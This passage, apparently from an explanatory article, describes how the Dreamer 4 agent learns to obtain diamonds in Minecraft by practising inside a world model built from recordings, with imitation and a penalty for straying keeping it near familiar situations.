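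The agent then learned without any new play in the real game. It obtained diamonds there in 0.7% of attempts, a task that takes a long chain of steps and that no agent had achieved from recordings alone. Dreamer 4 had an advantage over the policies that learned so little in frozen Atari models, which started from scratch. It first imitates human players, and its practice in imagination includes a penalty for straying far from what it imitated. It therefore spends most of its time in situations like those in the recordings, where its model is most likely to be accurate.
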